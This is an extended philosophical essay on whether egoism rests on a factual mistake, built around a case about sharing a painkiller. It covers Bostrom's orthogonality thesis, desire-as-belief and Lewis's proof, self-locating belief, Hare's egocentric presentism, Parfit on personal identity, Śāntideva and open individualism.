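One might expect the orthogonality thesis to stand or fall with Hume. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to hold certain beliefs, and that those beliefs would necessarily give it certain motives. If beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, as Hume thought, the objection fails. But Bostrom says that his thesis does not presuppose this, and describes three ways in which it could be true even if Hume was wrong:

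- The machine's beliefs might give it some motive to help others, which a strong enough standing desire for something else would override.
- The machine might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- The machine might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to what we call beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and thought this attitude irrational. Bostrom can accept this, since the man could still be a superb planner. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, Bostrom's thesis could still be true, provided an agent could plan superbly without the ability to grasp them.

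The orthogonality thesis therefore depends very little on the Humean view. For the same reason, it can't show that an egoist makes no mistake. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and a superintelligent egoist could be possible and still be wrong. It counts against Pearce's forecast that great intelligence would remove the egoist's error, but not against his claim that the egoist is making one.

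Yudkowsky agrees with Hume that an egoist can have all the facts right, but disagrees with him about moral judgements. In his comments on Pearce, he calls himself a moral cognitivist, meaning that he thinks moral judgements are true or false. When he judges that an act is wrong, he compares it with a standard, which he describes as a combination of physical fact and logical function. Whether the act meets that standard is a factual matter. A paperclip maximiser can also work out whether an act is wrong, but wrongness motivates it no more than human happiness does, and if it had to choose a new goal, it would choose paperclips again.

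We can replace the paperclips with an agent's own comfort. This egoist agrees that keeping the painkiller would be wrong, in exactly Yudkowsky's sense of "wrong", but keeps it anyway. Another commenter had argued that if harming cows really is bad, then rationality requires us to believe it, and that someone who believes an action is bad should not do it, other things being equal. The egoist meets the first requirement, since she believes that keeping the painkiller is wrong, but she has no motive to give it up. Yudkowsky thinks it is an illusion to expect the truth to motivate every possible mind. He takes Pearce to believe in facts so compelling that anyone who knew them would act on them, and says that he once felt the same way but abandoned the idea in 2003.

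This will not satisfy everyone who believes in moral truth. On Yudkowsky's account, "wrong" refers to one standard and "fewer paperclips" to another, and a judgement made by either standard can be accurate. Someone who thinks that the egoist *chooses* wrongly may think Yudkowsky has left out the truth about what she has reason to do. But if there is such a truth, Pearce still has to show that her self-favouring misrepresents it.

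### Desires as beliefs and as appearances

The most direct way to show that a preference can be true or false would be to deny that preferences and beliefs are separate. In *Desire as Belief*, Gregory (2022) argues that to want something is to believe that one has a normative reason to bring it about, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of doing so. He keeps Hume's principle that nobody acts without a desire, but holds that some beliefs *are* desires. He thinks this explains why it is usually rational to act on what one wants, since rationality consists in responding as well as one can to the facts about reasons. A review in the journal *Mind* traces the idea that desires are beliefs to Aristotle and the Stoics.

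If Gregory is right, every desire can be correct or incorrect, including Hume's preference about his finger. According to the description of Gregory's book on the bookseller Akademibokhandeln's website, this preference is foolish because it "misrepresents the relative worth of these things".

People do seem to believe they have reasons to do things they don't want to do. Gregory's example is Sarah, who says there are good reasons for her to give to charity but that she doesn't want to. He replies that "I don't want to" often means "I want not to". In that case Sarah has two conflicting desires, one for each set of reasons she believes she has. Ruth might say the same about handing over the dose, and often she too would have conflicting desires. But Gregory has to deny that anyone could sincerely believe she has a reason to help the stranger without wanting to help him at all. His view implies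 that an egoist who claims to be like this must be misdescribing herself, which seems a lot to conclude from a theory about what wanting is.

Gregory's theory does not show that Ruth is wrong either. She wants relief, so she believes that she has a reason to relieve her own pain, and she surely has one. If she is mistaken, it is in thinking that this reason outweighs her reason to help the stranger. An egoist could accept everything Gregory says about desire and still insist that her own desires are accurate.

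Bernard Williams resisted this approach. Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good* reconstructs his view as holding that it takes an "extra step" to get from wanting something to thinking of it as good. Animals make this plausible. A cat with a thorn in its paw wants the thorn out, but it is hard to believe that the cat makes judgments about value.

Dennis Stampe, Graham Oddie and Sergio Tenenbaum have defended views on which a desire is more like a perception than a judgement. When Ruth wants relief, relief *seems* good to her, much as one of the Müller-Lyer lines seems longer than the other. The cat is less of a problem for this view, because things can seem a certain way to a creature with no opinions about them. The view also fits Pearce's claim that the egocentric bias operates below the level of stated belief.

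At least one philosopher has drawn Pearce's conclusion, or something close to it. In *The guise of the good and the problem of partiality*, Hazlett (2018) accepts a version of the guise of the good and notes that our special concern for ourselves does not correspond to what is absolutely good. He rejects three ways of removing the conflict and proposes that such partial attitudes are "a species of illusion". He calls this a concessive strategy in the abstract of a talk for Washington University in St. Louis' *Moral Psychology Lab Meeting*. The name fits, because if partiality is an illusion, a father's special concern for his own daughter presumably is too. In a later book, *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, Hazlett holds that a desire is accurate only if its object is good, according to a review by Gregory (2026). The university's page on the book lists this as a view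 he takes from Anscombe, so she inspired the idea that desires can be inaccurate as well as giving us the shopping list example.

Milona and Schroeder start from much the same conflict and draw the opposite conclusion. They ask what would make it true that a desire is about goodness. They propose that a theory of what a kind of perception represents is plausible only if normal, healthy perceptions of that kind are accurate, or if we can explain the errors as we explain illusions. We would reject the claim that when things look square to us, our experience represents them as triangular, because it makes healthy people wrong nearly every time they look at a square. We can accept that the Müller-Lyer figure misleads us because the habits responsible for the error are accurate elsewhere. In ordinary buildings, a line with splayed ends is usually farther away than its size on the retina suggests,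 and really is longer.

Milona and Schroeder then describe an Olympic runner who wants to win the 400 metres and wants her rivals to lose. Her rivals want the reverse. Who wins makes little or no difference to the total amount of good, so if each desire represents the runner's own victory as good and the others' as not good, most of the runners' desires are false. In another example, two mothers in a hungry village each want the food to go to their own family and not to the other's. Nothing seems to be wrong with any of these people. Their desires respond to considerations such as "that is my family" and "I would get the medal", which have no bearing on what is good from no particular point of view. They conclude that desires are not about that kind of goodness.

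Pearce could reply that natural selection doesn't select for accuracy, so we should expect systematic error. This explains how we might have false representations, but not why they are representations of impersonal goodness. If self-concern has never tracked impersonal goodness, the theory needs some other reason to think that self-concern represents it.

He has a better reply in the case of pain. Ruth's relief would be good from anyone's point of view, and so would the stranger's. Her desire is right about this and wrong only about how much each pain matters, so that her own pain of 3 seems to matter more than the stranger's pain of 9. That is more like a normal illusion, in which a reliable process exaggerates something. But he still has to assume that the weight Ruth gives to each pain is an impression of how much it matters from no particular point of view. A Humean would say that the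 weight is just how much she cares.

### Lewis's proof

David Lewis, a defender of Hume, thought he could disprove a view that some of Hume's opponents need, a precise version of the idea that we want things to the extent that we believe they are good. He published one proof in 1988 and a simpler one in 1996, which *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) sets out and discusses.

Let *A* be the statement that Ruth gets the dose, and *G* the statement that it is good that she gets it. *P*(*G*) is the probability she gives to *G*, and *V*(*A*) measures how much she wants *A* to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument goes as follows:

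1. If desire matches belief about goodness, *V*(*A*) = *P*(*G*). This has to hold at all times, whatever she has learned.
2. Learning that *A* is true should not change how much she wants it. When she asks herself how welcome the dose would be, she is already imagining that she gets it.
3. After she learns *A*, the probability she gives to *G* is *P*(*G* given *A*). By step 1, this is now also the strength of her desire.
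4. By step 2, the strength of her desire has not changed, so *P*(*G* given *A*) = *P*(*G*).

In other words, whether Ruth gets the dose can never be evidence about whether it is good that she does. This may be true at first, but she can easily learn something that makes it false. Suppose she starts out thinking that all four combinations of *A* and *G* are equally likely. A doctor she trusts completely then tells her that *A* and *G* are not both true, so she rules out one combination.

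| Possibility | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| She gets the dose, and this is good | 1/4 | 0 |
| She gets the dose, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't get the dose, though it would be good if she did | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She doesn't get the dose, and it would not be good if she did | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Before the message, *P*(*G*) and *P*(*G* given *A*) are both one-half. Afterwards, *P*(*G*) is one-third and *P*(*G* given *A*) is 0. If her desire always matches her belief, she now wants the dose to degree one-third but would not want it at all if she learned she was going to get it, which contradicts step 2. The contradiction remains even if her desire only roughly matches her belief, or is merely proportional to it, because the two probabilities can differ widely.

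Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but point out that it assumes *G* is the same statement throughout. Suppose that "this is good" means something like "I approve of this". The claim it expresses then depends on the speaker's state of mind and may change whenever her probabilities change, so her belief and her desire could continue to match. Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy, because we would then have no grounds for reading *G* as the claim that *A* is *objectively* good. Hájek and Pettit reply that the move succeeds even if it is easy.

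It does not show that Pearce is right, though. If Ruth's desire to keep the dose amounts to the belief that she approves of keeping it, the belief is true. Hájek and Pettit also describe a less permissive version, in which the right act for a person is the one she expects to do the most good. People's expectations can differ in this version, but goodness is the same for everyone. If relieving the worse pain does more good, a well-informed Ruth who wanted to keep the dose would be wrong by her own estimates. This version would support Pearce's conclusion, but mostly because it assumes that goodness is the same for everyone.

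Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, object to messages like the doctor's, which mix facts with values. They describe each possible world as a factual state paired with an evaluative state, which settles what is good. If a person treats the two as independent, so that the probability of a pair is the product of the probabilities of its two states, learning facts never changes her views about values. The equation in step 4 then holds for purely factual statements whose goodness is a purely evaluative matter, and it keeps holding however many facts she learns. It works best for complete descriptions of the facts, because whether it is good for Ruth to get the dose depends partly on the state of the stranger's ribs.

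Bradley and List would give up step 2 for people whose views about facts and values are not independent. In their decathlon example, an athlete who jumps well and sprints badly will prefer a scoring standard that favours jumping, but she may prefer a different one if she learns that she is going to sprint well. Similarly, if Ruth thinks that getting the dose would be a sign that it was bad for her, learning that she will get it would unsurprisingly make her less enthusiastic. Lewis's proof therefore works only where one of its premises is implausible. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, go further and show that this premise is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory that Lewis used. They still refute any version of the equation that allows only two levels of goodness.

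The equation is a strange measure of desire in any case. Suppose Ruth is certain that a cup of tea would be good, and thinks there is an even chance that an experimental treatment would be good, because it would cure her for life. According to the equation, she wants the tea twice as much as the treatment. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, suggests that people should want things in proportion to their *expected* goodness, which depends on how good a thing would be as well as how likely it is to be good. If the tea is worth 1 and the cure is worth 100, Ruth should want the treatment 50 times as much as the tea. Broome's version is consistent with decision theory, but he thinks that Humeans should accept it too, so it doesn't show that desires are beliefs.

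J. Robert G. Williams (2010) argues in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that changing to causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they bring about rather than by what they are evidence for, offers no easy way around Lewis's proof. But the proof is an argument against one equation between a degree of desire and a degree of belief, not a general argument that desires can't be true or false. It doesn't affect the appearance theories, because appearances don't have to match beliefs. A line can look longer to someone who is certain that it isn't.

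### What an egoist's desire would claim

Suppose, then, that desires do contain claims, and that Ruth and the stranger each want the dose for themselves. The table lists four claims their desires might contain. It relies on Pearce's assumption that one outcome can be better than another from nobody's point of view.

| Claim in Ruth's desire | Claim in the stranger's desire | Could both be true? | Is Ruth's claim true? |
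|---|---|---|---|
| My relief would be good | My relief would be good | Yes | Yes |
| My relief would be better than his, period | My relief would be better than hers, period | No | No, because his pain is worse |
| My relief would be better for me than his | My relief would be better for me than hers | Yes | Yes |
| I have more reason to relieve my pain than his | I have more reason to relieve my pain than hers | Yes | Disputed |

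Only "better, period" makes Ruth straightforwardly wrong. It can conflict with "better for me", though the two are easy to confuse. In Milona and Schroeder's example, it would be better for the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer if he were not punished, but better, period, if he were. Some philosophers, including Philippa Foot, have doubted whether "better, period" describes a property of outcomes. If they are right, Ruth's desire couldn't misrepresent that property, though it might still be wrong about something else.

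If Ruth's desire does claim that her relief would be better, period, then the stranger's matching claim about his own relief is true because he is in more pain, even though he may be just as selfish as she is. To find an error they share, we have to look at the weights they give to other people's pain. Someone who gives other people's pain a weight of 0.2 treats one unit of her own pain as equal to five of theirs. Taken as a claim about what matters from no particular point of view, this is false whoever makes it, and if Ruth and the stranger both make it, they contradict each other. This is probably the best statement of what Pearce means when he says that egoists are mistaken, but it depends entirely on reading the weight as a claim of that kind.

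An egoist's desires may well represent their objects as "better for me", but desires in general can't. In Milona and Schroeder's example, Kunal hears that a friend of a friend is up for a promotion and hopes that she gets it, though it will do nothing for him. If every desire represented its object as good for the person who has the desire, Kunal's would be false, and kindness would be the illusion instead of self-favouring. Treating selfish desires as about what is good for oneself, and kind ones as about what is good, period, would still leave out the two mothers in the hungry village, because each wants food for several people and cares about some of them more than others. Their desires track a sum that gives different people different weights, and the weights depend on who has the desire.

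Milona and Schroeder suggest that desires represent reasons instead. When the runner wants to win, the fact that training will help her seems to her to be a reason to train. Her rivals have similar reasons to train, and all of them can be right, since a reason for one person to train doesn't imply that the world would be better if she won. Likewise, Ruth's desire for the dose need not contradict the stranger's. An egoist in this sense also claims much less than someone who thinks that everybody ought to promote her happiness, a view that Hájek and Pettit call egomaniacal. She may think that the stranger has every reason to take the dose himself if he can get to it first.

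The claims that clear the egoist of error all use the phrases "for me" and "my pain". She is entitled to these phrases only if they refer to something that can support her special concern for herself. If that concern rests on a false belief about what she is, Hume would allow us to call it unreasonable, in the same loose sense that it is unreasonable to fear a burglar who isn't there.

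## Metaphysical arguments: the privileged viewpoint and the separate self

When Ruth says "my pain", she might be relying on either of two beliefs. One is that her own point of view has a special place in the world, which is roughly what Pearce thinks we all half-believe. The other is that she is a separate thing that lasts from birth to death, so that a pain next year could belong to her in a way that the stranger's pain never could. If either belief is false and her self-favouring depends on it, she is making the kind of factual mistake Pearce describes.

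### Knowing which one you are

The American philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, and eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) asks what he came to believe at that moment. It can't have been just "John Perry is making a mess", because he could have believed that while forgetting that he was John Perry, and then he would have carried on pushing his cart. Similarly, believing "The only bearded philosopher in this shop is making a mess" would have made him look at his own sack only if he had also believed "I am that philosopher". Whatever replaces "I" in the first belief, it explains what he did only when combined with another belief that contains "I".

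Perry uses the term "locating beliefs" for beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is. Philosophers now usually call them self-locating beliefs. A professor may know all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but get up from his desk only when he realises that it starts *now*. Two lost campers could believe every sentence in the same guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside.

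In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) takes the idea further with a story about two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every true proposition, which for Lewis means they know exactly which possible world they live in, but neither knows which god he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew every true proposition. Lewis concludes that he would learn that he has a certain property, such as living on the tallest mountain. Such a belief is correct if the believer has the property.

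Suppose that the god on the coldest mountain is about to have a headache, and that both gods are thoroughly selfish. They know how bad the headache will be and how to prevent it, but neither can yet favour himself, because he doesn't know whether the headache will be his. A selfish agent who knows where he is therefore knows something that even a complete impartial description of the world leaves out.

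Kind agents need the same knowledge. Perry's aim in the supermarket, to stop a mess, wasn't selfish, but he couldn't achieve it until he knew that the leaking sack was his. If Ruth decides to give the dose away, she still has to know which hand is hers.

"This pain is mine" is therefore true when Ruth says it about her ankle, and it helps explain why she bandages her ankle and not the stranger's ribs. The stranger can truly say the same words about his ribs. Neither of them has said anything about whose pain is more important. The same is true of their desires. Turner (2009) points out in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* that on Lewis's view desires have properties as their content, just as beliefs do. Ruth and the stranger each want *to be free of pain*, and neither desire implies that the person who has it occupies a privileged viewpoint.

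Self-locating beliefs can be false. In one of Hare's examples, you have been in a train crash and can't remember your name. You know that there are two survivors, A and B, and that A is about to have agonising surgery. You hope to be B. If you wrongly concluded that you were B, you might spend your last pound on B's comfort. If someone then told you the truth, you would spend it on A instead, but you would be exactly as selfish as before.

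Some philosophers doubt that "I" is special even in this modest way. In 2013, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever set out to show that "the entire topic is an illusion". *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes these words and describes Perry's reply to Cappelen and Dever as devastating. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still maintains that there are, at least in the sense he originally meant. The egoist need not take a side. Even if "I" worked much like any other name, Ruth would still be in pain and could still want Ruth to feel better.

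### A world with one special person in it

Conitzer (2020) acknowledges that few philosophers think the world itself singles out one subject. Caspar Hare, a philosopher at MIT, has defended this idea, which he calls egocentric presentism, in two papers and a book, *On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects* (2009). Everyone's experiences are present *to* the person who has them, but Hare adds that only one person's experiences are simply present. He models this on the A-theory of time, according to which one moment really is *now*, and not just now for the people living then.

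In the book, the special person is its author, Caspar Hare. Johnston (2009), in the *Introduction*, congratulates readers on having an author so well placed to describe this person. But Hare encourages each reader to think the same of themselves, and he told MIT News that other people exist and are fully conscious. When someone else says that her pain is present, Hare thinks her statement is false, "but rightly so", because it is true from her point of view.

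His main reason for believing this is that it would reconcile two common preferences. Markosian gives an example in *Are You Special?*, a review of the book. Most of us would rather boiling water burned someone else's hand than our own, and we would also rather there was less pain in the world. These preferences conflict if I must choose between burning my own hand and burning the hands of several people in Russia. But if my pains are present and theirs are not, and present pain is worse, then sparing my own hand might produce the better outcome.

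Markosian isn't persuaded. He says that he has plenty of conflicting preferences, and that this is no reason to adopt a strange theory of the universe. He thinks his evidence supports the view that he is one conscious organism among billions, and that presence is a relation between an experience and the organism that has it. He also asks why presence should attach to just one person, and why to this one, and finds it hard to see how Hare could answer.

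McDaniel (2012), in *Caspar Hare, On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects*, grants for the sake of argument that presence exists, but suggests that it might be related to some more general property as red is related to being coloured. Your experiences would then have one "colour", the stranger's another and mine a third, and nothing would follow about which mattered most. McDaniel also thinks the whole project is unnecessary. Many people believe they may sometimes favour themselves even when another choice would do more good overall. They can believe this without supposing that their own pain is worse than anyone else's, just as a parent can put his own child first without thinking her superior to other children.

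Ruth needs egocentric presentism even less than McDaniel's ordinary person does. Hare offers it to people who want both to bring about the best outcome and to favour themselves. Ruth is a complete egoist and doesn't care about the best outcome, so she has nothing to reconcile. Nor would the theory settle how selfish she should be. Hare says he would rather have a hangnail than let someone else's leg be crushed, so the presence of his own pain can't outweigh everything. He needs a rule for how much extra weight a present pain deserves, and the fact that it is present doesn't supply one.

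Hare and Pearce both take seriously the idea that self-favouring goes with being special. Hare concludes that he must be special, while Pearce concludes that he must be making a mistake in favouring himself. If anyone really did keep the painkiller because of Hare's theory, refuting the theory might well persuade him to hand the painkiller over. But I doubt there are many such people, since there were plenty of egoists before Hare published the theory in 2009.

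Conitzer suggests that more people should agree with Hare than do. He argues that anyone who believes in a privileged *now* should also believe in a privileged *I*, because the main arguments for a privileged present (the A-theory) work better as arguments for both together, and the main arguments against it don't work against the combination. Many people feel sure that the present is special, but someone who finds it absurd that Caspar Hare's viewpoint should be privileged may use the same argument to reject the privileged present too.

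### From no special viewpoint to equal weight

Pearce thinks that if nobody is special, an ideally rational agent would give equal weight to everybody's preferences. We can check whether this follows by writing down the weights that Ruth and the stranger give to their own pain and to each other's.

| Arrangement | Ruth's weight on herself | Ruth's weight on the stranger | Stranger's weight on himself | Stranger's weight on Ruth |
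|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth is special | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Each favours himself or herself | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Everyone counts equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If no person is privileged, swapping the two people's names should leave the arrangement unchanged. The swap changes the first row, because it makes the stranger the special person, but it leaves the other three rows unchanged. The same is true with more people. Reshuffling the names leaves an arrangement unchanged as long as everyone gives one fixed weight to himself and one fixed weight to each other person, even if the two weights differ.

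The absence of a privileged viewpoint therefore rules out the view of the egomaniac, who thinks that everybody should put her first, but not that of the egoist, who can admit that the stranger's position is just like her own. To conclude that everyone's pain should have equal weight, Pearce needs to add that the weight of a pain should depend only on what it is like, not on the chooser's relation to it. That may be true, but it is a principle about choice, and he can't derive it from a scientific picture of the world.

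His comparison with Earth-centred physics has the same gap. Physicists stopped treating the Earth as the fixed centre of everything, but they still measured distances and speeds from where they were standing. A passenger on a train can correctly say that her coffee isn't moving relative to the train, without believing that the train is the centre of the universe. An egoist can similarly say that her pain matters more *to her*. She would be making the old astronomers' mistake only if she said that her pain matters more from every point of view.

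The bottom row of the table is also a problem for Pearce. If someone removes every point of view from her picture of the world and finds no reason to put herself first, she may find no reason to relieve pain either. Pearce relies on his idea that pleasure and pain have value built into them, which would rule out the bottom row. Two rows would remain, and in one of them Ruth keeps the dose.

### Whether there is a lasting self to favour

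Ruth could agree with all of this and still assume that she is one lasting person with a future of her own to look after. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that most of us are wrong about what being a lasting person involves. He defended reductionism, the view that a person's existence just consists of the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected thoughts, feelings and other events. On this view there is no soul, and once we know all about these connections, there is no further fact about whether some future person will be you.

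His best-known argument is about division:

1. A person could survive the destruction of half his brain, and could survive if surgeons moved the remaining half into another body.
2. Now suppose that surgeons put each half into a different body, and that both of the people who wake up have his memories, character and plans.
3. They can't both be him, since they are two people and he was one. Neither has a better claim than the other. So it seems that he is neither of them.
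4. But his relation to each of them contains everything it would have contained if the other half had been lost, and in that case he would have survived. Having two successors instead of one can hardly be as bad as dying.
5. What matters in survival is therefore not identity but the psychological connections, which can hold between one person and two.

For people this is science fiction, though an AI that someone could copy would meet it in earnest.

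Parfit then asks how reductionism affects our reasons for self-concern. What he calls the Extreme Claim is that only a deep further fact could have justified special concern for our own futures, so without one we have no reason for it. The Moderate Claim is that the psychological connections give us a reason. Parfit thought both claims were defensible.

Suppose Ruth gives a weight of 1 to her own pain today, 1 to her own pain next year and 0.2 to the stranger's. If she accepts the Extreme Claim, she has no more reason to care about next year's Ruth than about the stranger. She could respond by raising the stranger's weight to 1, as Pearce hopes. She could equally well lower the weight on next year's Ruth to 0.2, stop going to the dentist, and be no kinder to anyone. The Extreme Claim implies that the two weights should be equal, but not what they should be. The Moderate Claim provides even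 less reason to raise the stranger's weight. If next year's Ruth will share nine-tenths of her present memories and intentions, Ruth might reduce the weight on her to 0.9 and leave the stranger's at 0.2.

Parfit wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that when he changed his view the walls disappeared. He became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about other people's. This is only one man's experience, and Shaun Nichols and colleagues later found that Tibetan Buddhist monks, who deny that there is a lasting self, feared death more than the other groups surveyed.

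The best case for the hopeful response relies on the time a painkiller takes to work. If Ruth lasts only for a moment, she can't be selfish in the ordinary way, because the woman who will feel better in twenty minutes isn't her. Whoever gets the dose, Ruth is giving it to someone else, and the stranger with the painful ribs needs it more. I think this is a good argument, but it only changes the question to which other person she should favour. Ruth may care more about the woman who will soon have her painful ankle than about the stranger, much as a mother cares more about her own daughter than about the neighbour's. She can do so without believing that she and that woman are the same person.

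In "The Importance of Being Identical" (1976), Perry suggested that we care about our own futures largely because of our projects. If I want to finish a book, I have a good reason to care about what happens to me tomorrow, since nobody else is as likely to finish it. If a benign impostor took over my life with all my memories and intentions, I would have much the same reason to care about him. On this account, identity isn't important in itself, but self-concern still makes sense, and someone who stopped believing in a deep self would carry on much as before. The account explains concern for our projects better than concern about pain, since a person with a sore ankle wants it to stop hurting whether or not she has plans for the morning.

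Mark Johnston objected more directly in "Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves" (1997), arguing that ordinary self-concern never depended on a theory about souls or further facts. People don't need metaphysics to justify looking after themselves, their friends and their families. He also attacked Parfit's reasoning that if being the same person just consists in certain connections, then only the connections can matter. The same reasoning, he said, would lead us to say that a person just consists in particles, that the movements of particles don't matter, and hence that people don't matter. Johnston thought that if a person divided, it would be reasonable to extend our concern to both successors, but that so strange a case didn't show that identity is unimportant in normal ones.

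I think Johnston is right that most egoists hold no theory that an argument could refute, but he later became much less sympathetic to egoism. In *Surviving Death* (2010), he argued that there is no persisting self worth the special concern we give it, and that good people, who identify with everyone who comes after them, in some sense live on in those people. Even so, a person's giving up the self benefits humanity only if that person is already good or willing to become good.

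### Śāntideva and suffering without an owner

Twelve hundred years before Parfit, the Indian Buddhist monk Śāntideva had tried to get from the absence of a self to universal compassion in a few lines of verse. The passage, verses 90 to 103 in the eighth chapter of his *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a guide to the life of someone seeking enlightenment for the sake of all beings, goes roughly like this:

- Everyone wants happiness and dislikes suffering, just as I do. What is so special about me that I protect only myself? (90-96)
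- If I ignore other people's suffering because it doesn't hurt me, why do I guard against my own future suffering? That doesn't hurt me now either. (97)
- It is no good answering that it will be *me* who suffers, because it is one person who dies and another who is born. (98)
- Nor can I say that each sufferer should look after his own pain. A pain in the foot isn't in the hand, but the hand helps the foot. (99)
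- We may be used to thinking of ourselves in this way, but if the habit is unreasonable we should drop it. (100)
- A series of moments, like a queue, and a collection of parts, like an army, are not real things in their own right. So suffering has no owner, and we should prevent it simply because it is suffering. (101-102)
- Nobody disputes that we should prevent suffering. If we should prevent any of it, we should prevent all of it. If not, that applies to my own suffering too. (103)

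The last verse acknowledges that the argument could lead to indifference to everyone's pain, including one's own. Śāntideva avoids this by adding that nobody disputes that suffering is worth preventing. But an egoist might dispute it, because she has always wanted to prevent *her* suffering. If someone convinces her that it isn't really hers, she may stop caring about suffering at all, or keep caring about her own out of habit. The compassion comes from the belief that suffering is bad whoever has it, which Śāntideva already held before he began arguing about the self.

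The analogy of the hand and the foot is appealing, but it doesn't quite show what he wants it to, because a hand has no interests that could compete with the foot's. If hands could feel and choose, their interests might conflict with the foot's.

Paul Williams, a British scholar of Buddhism, thought the argument was disastrous. In *Altruism and Reality* (1998), he asked which self Śāntideva was denying. Buddhists generally accept that persons exist in the conventional sense, as queues and armies do, but deny that there is an unchanging self underneath. If Śāntideva denies only the unchanging self, Ruth and the stranger are still two conventional persons, so one pain is hers and the other his, and she can still be selfish. If he also denies conventional persons, there is nobody to be in pain and nobody to help. Williams did not think a pain could exist without someone to feel it, and he concluded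 that Śāntideva had destroyed the path he was recommending.

Mark Siderits replied in 2000 by reading Śāntideva as holding a view like Parfit's. On his reconstruction, pains are ultimately real and persons are useful fictions. Looking after one body in particular is useful because each of us is usually best placed to do it, and there would be more pain if nobody took special care of themselves. But this justifies acting on the fiction only when doing so reduces pain. If Ruth can do more good by giving away the dose, she is no longer justified in keeping it.

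This answers Williams's complaint fairly well if we can make sense of pains without owners. But it still assumes that the purpose of our useful fictions is to reduce everybody's pain, and Ruth might think the purpose of hers is to look after herself. Śāntideva's own beliefs also raise a difficulty. He belonged to the Madhyamaka school, which holds that nothing exists ultimately, including pains. If pains and persons are equally conventional, it is hard to see why only persons should lose their importance.

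In 2011, Stephen Harris reviewed the reconstructions of Śāntideva's argument by Williams, Siderits and John Pettit and found none of them convincing. He suggested that Śāntideva may have been offering meditation techniques rather than a proof. Verse 90 does begin with an instruction to meditate. If Harris is right, the verses might still make people kinder, but that would not show that selfish people hold a false belief.

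One can even use the absence of a self to argue for the opposite conclusion. In his introduction to Hare's book, Johnston suggests that Hare is in effect assuming a no-self theory. If experiences are never present *to* anyone, then when I compare my scalded hand with the scalded hands in Russia, all I can say is that this pain is present and those are not. That is closer to Hare's view than to universal compassion. Markosian thinks the easiest reply is to accept that there are selves, but he adds that believers in no-self can instead insist that all experiences are equally present. Śāntideva would surely have agreed, but he would have needed this as an extra claim, because the absence of a self is compatible both with all experiences being present and with only some of them being present.

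### The view that everyone is the same person

On a bolder theory, there is a subject of experience, but only one, and all of us are it. Daniel Kolak named this view open individualism and defended it in *I Am You* (2004). In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Identity and the AI Revolution with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2020), the consciousness researcher Gómez Emilsson contrasts it with closed individualism, the common-sense view that you begin at birth and end at death, and with empty individualism, the view that you exist only as a single moment of experience. He points out that the feeling of continuing from one second to the next fits all three, so it isn't much evidence for any of them.

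Kolak accepts that there are boundaries between people. Our bodies are in different places, and you can't remember my childhood. But he argues that none of these boundaries could make us two different subjects, since one subject could have such boundaries within its own life, as I do when I can't remember most of my own childhood.

Arnold Zuboff had reached a similar view in his 1990 article "One Self". He thought an experience is mine because of its immediacy, the way it seems to be here and now and happening to me. But every experience is like that for whoever has it, so he concluded that every experience is mine.

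Zuboff also had an argument from probability. Imagine a hotel in which a thousand people are asleep. The organisers toss a coin. If it lands heads they wake everyone, and if it lands tails they wake one person at random. You wake up. You should now be almost certain, at odds of 1,000 to 1, that the coin landed heads, because you were sure to be woken if it did and had only a one in a thousand chance if it landed tails. Zuboff thinks that your existence is like waking up in the hotel. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm reached one particular egg, and the same had to happen for each of your ancestors, so your existence was extremely unlikely, whereas it was practically inevitable if every conscious being is you.

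The reasoning about the hotel is sound, but the comparison with birth is doubtful. The sleepers already existed, and any of them might have gone on sleeping. Ruth did not exist before her conception, so she could not have missed a chance to be born. If another sperm had fertilised the egg, there would have been no Ruth, and somebody else might now be marvelling at her own luck in being born.

Gómez Emilsson gives another reason for caution. People who take large doses of psychedelics often report merging with the rest of the cosmos, and they come back convinced that we are all one consciousness. He observes that this may only be a change in their sense of who they are, not a discovery about what exists.

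If the theory were true, it would suit Pearce's argument very well. Ruth could keep her present aims. She would still be a prudent egoist, but she would have learned that the broken ribs were hers as well as the sprained ankle, and she would hand over the dose because the ribs hurt more. Of all the mistakes an egoist might be making, this is the one whose correction would most obviously change her behaviour, but it is also the hardest to believe she is making.

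Even a convert to open individualism might not behave as expected. Telling Ruth "the stranger is you" would not make her feel the pain in his ribs from where she is sitting, and she might decide that she had really cared all along about how things felt from there. The single subject would still need self-locating beliefs to know which pair of hands it was using. Gómez Emilsson concedes that two open individualists can agree about what exists and disagree about what is valuable. They can also disagree about other facts. One might accept that all consciousness is his own but deny that animals have any, and then he could order the hamburger without guilt.

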